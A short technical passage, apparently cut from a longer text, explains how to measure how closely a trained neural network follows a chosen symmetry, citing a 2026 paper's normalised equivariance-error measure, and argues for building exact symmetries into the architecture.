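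Neural networks don't offer such a clean fallback, as the unreliable results of augmentation show. A designer who chooses a preference should therefore measure how closely the trained network follows it. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) does this by taking the difference between the network's output for a transformed input and the transformed output for the original input. It then divides the difference by the sizes of the weights and the input, so that rescaling either one doesn't change the result. If the application requires the symmetry to hold exactly on inputs that nobody can collect, building it in is safer than relying on the network to learn it.
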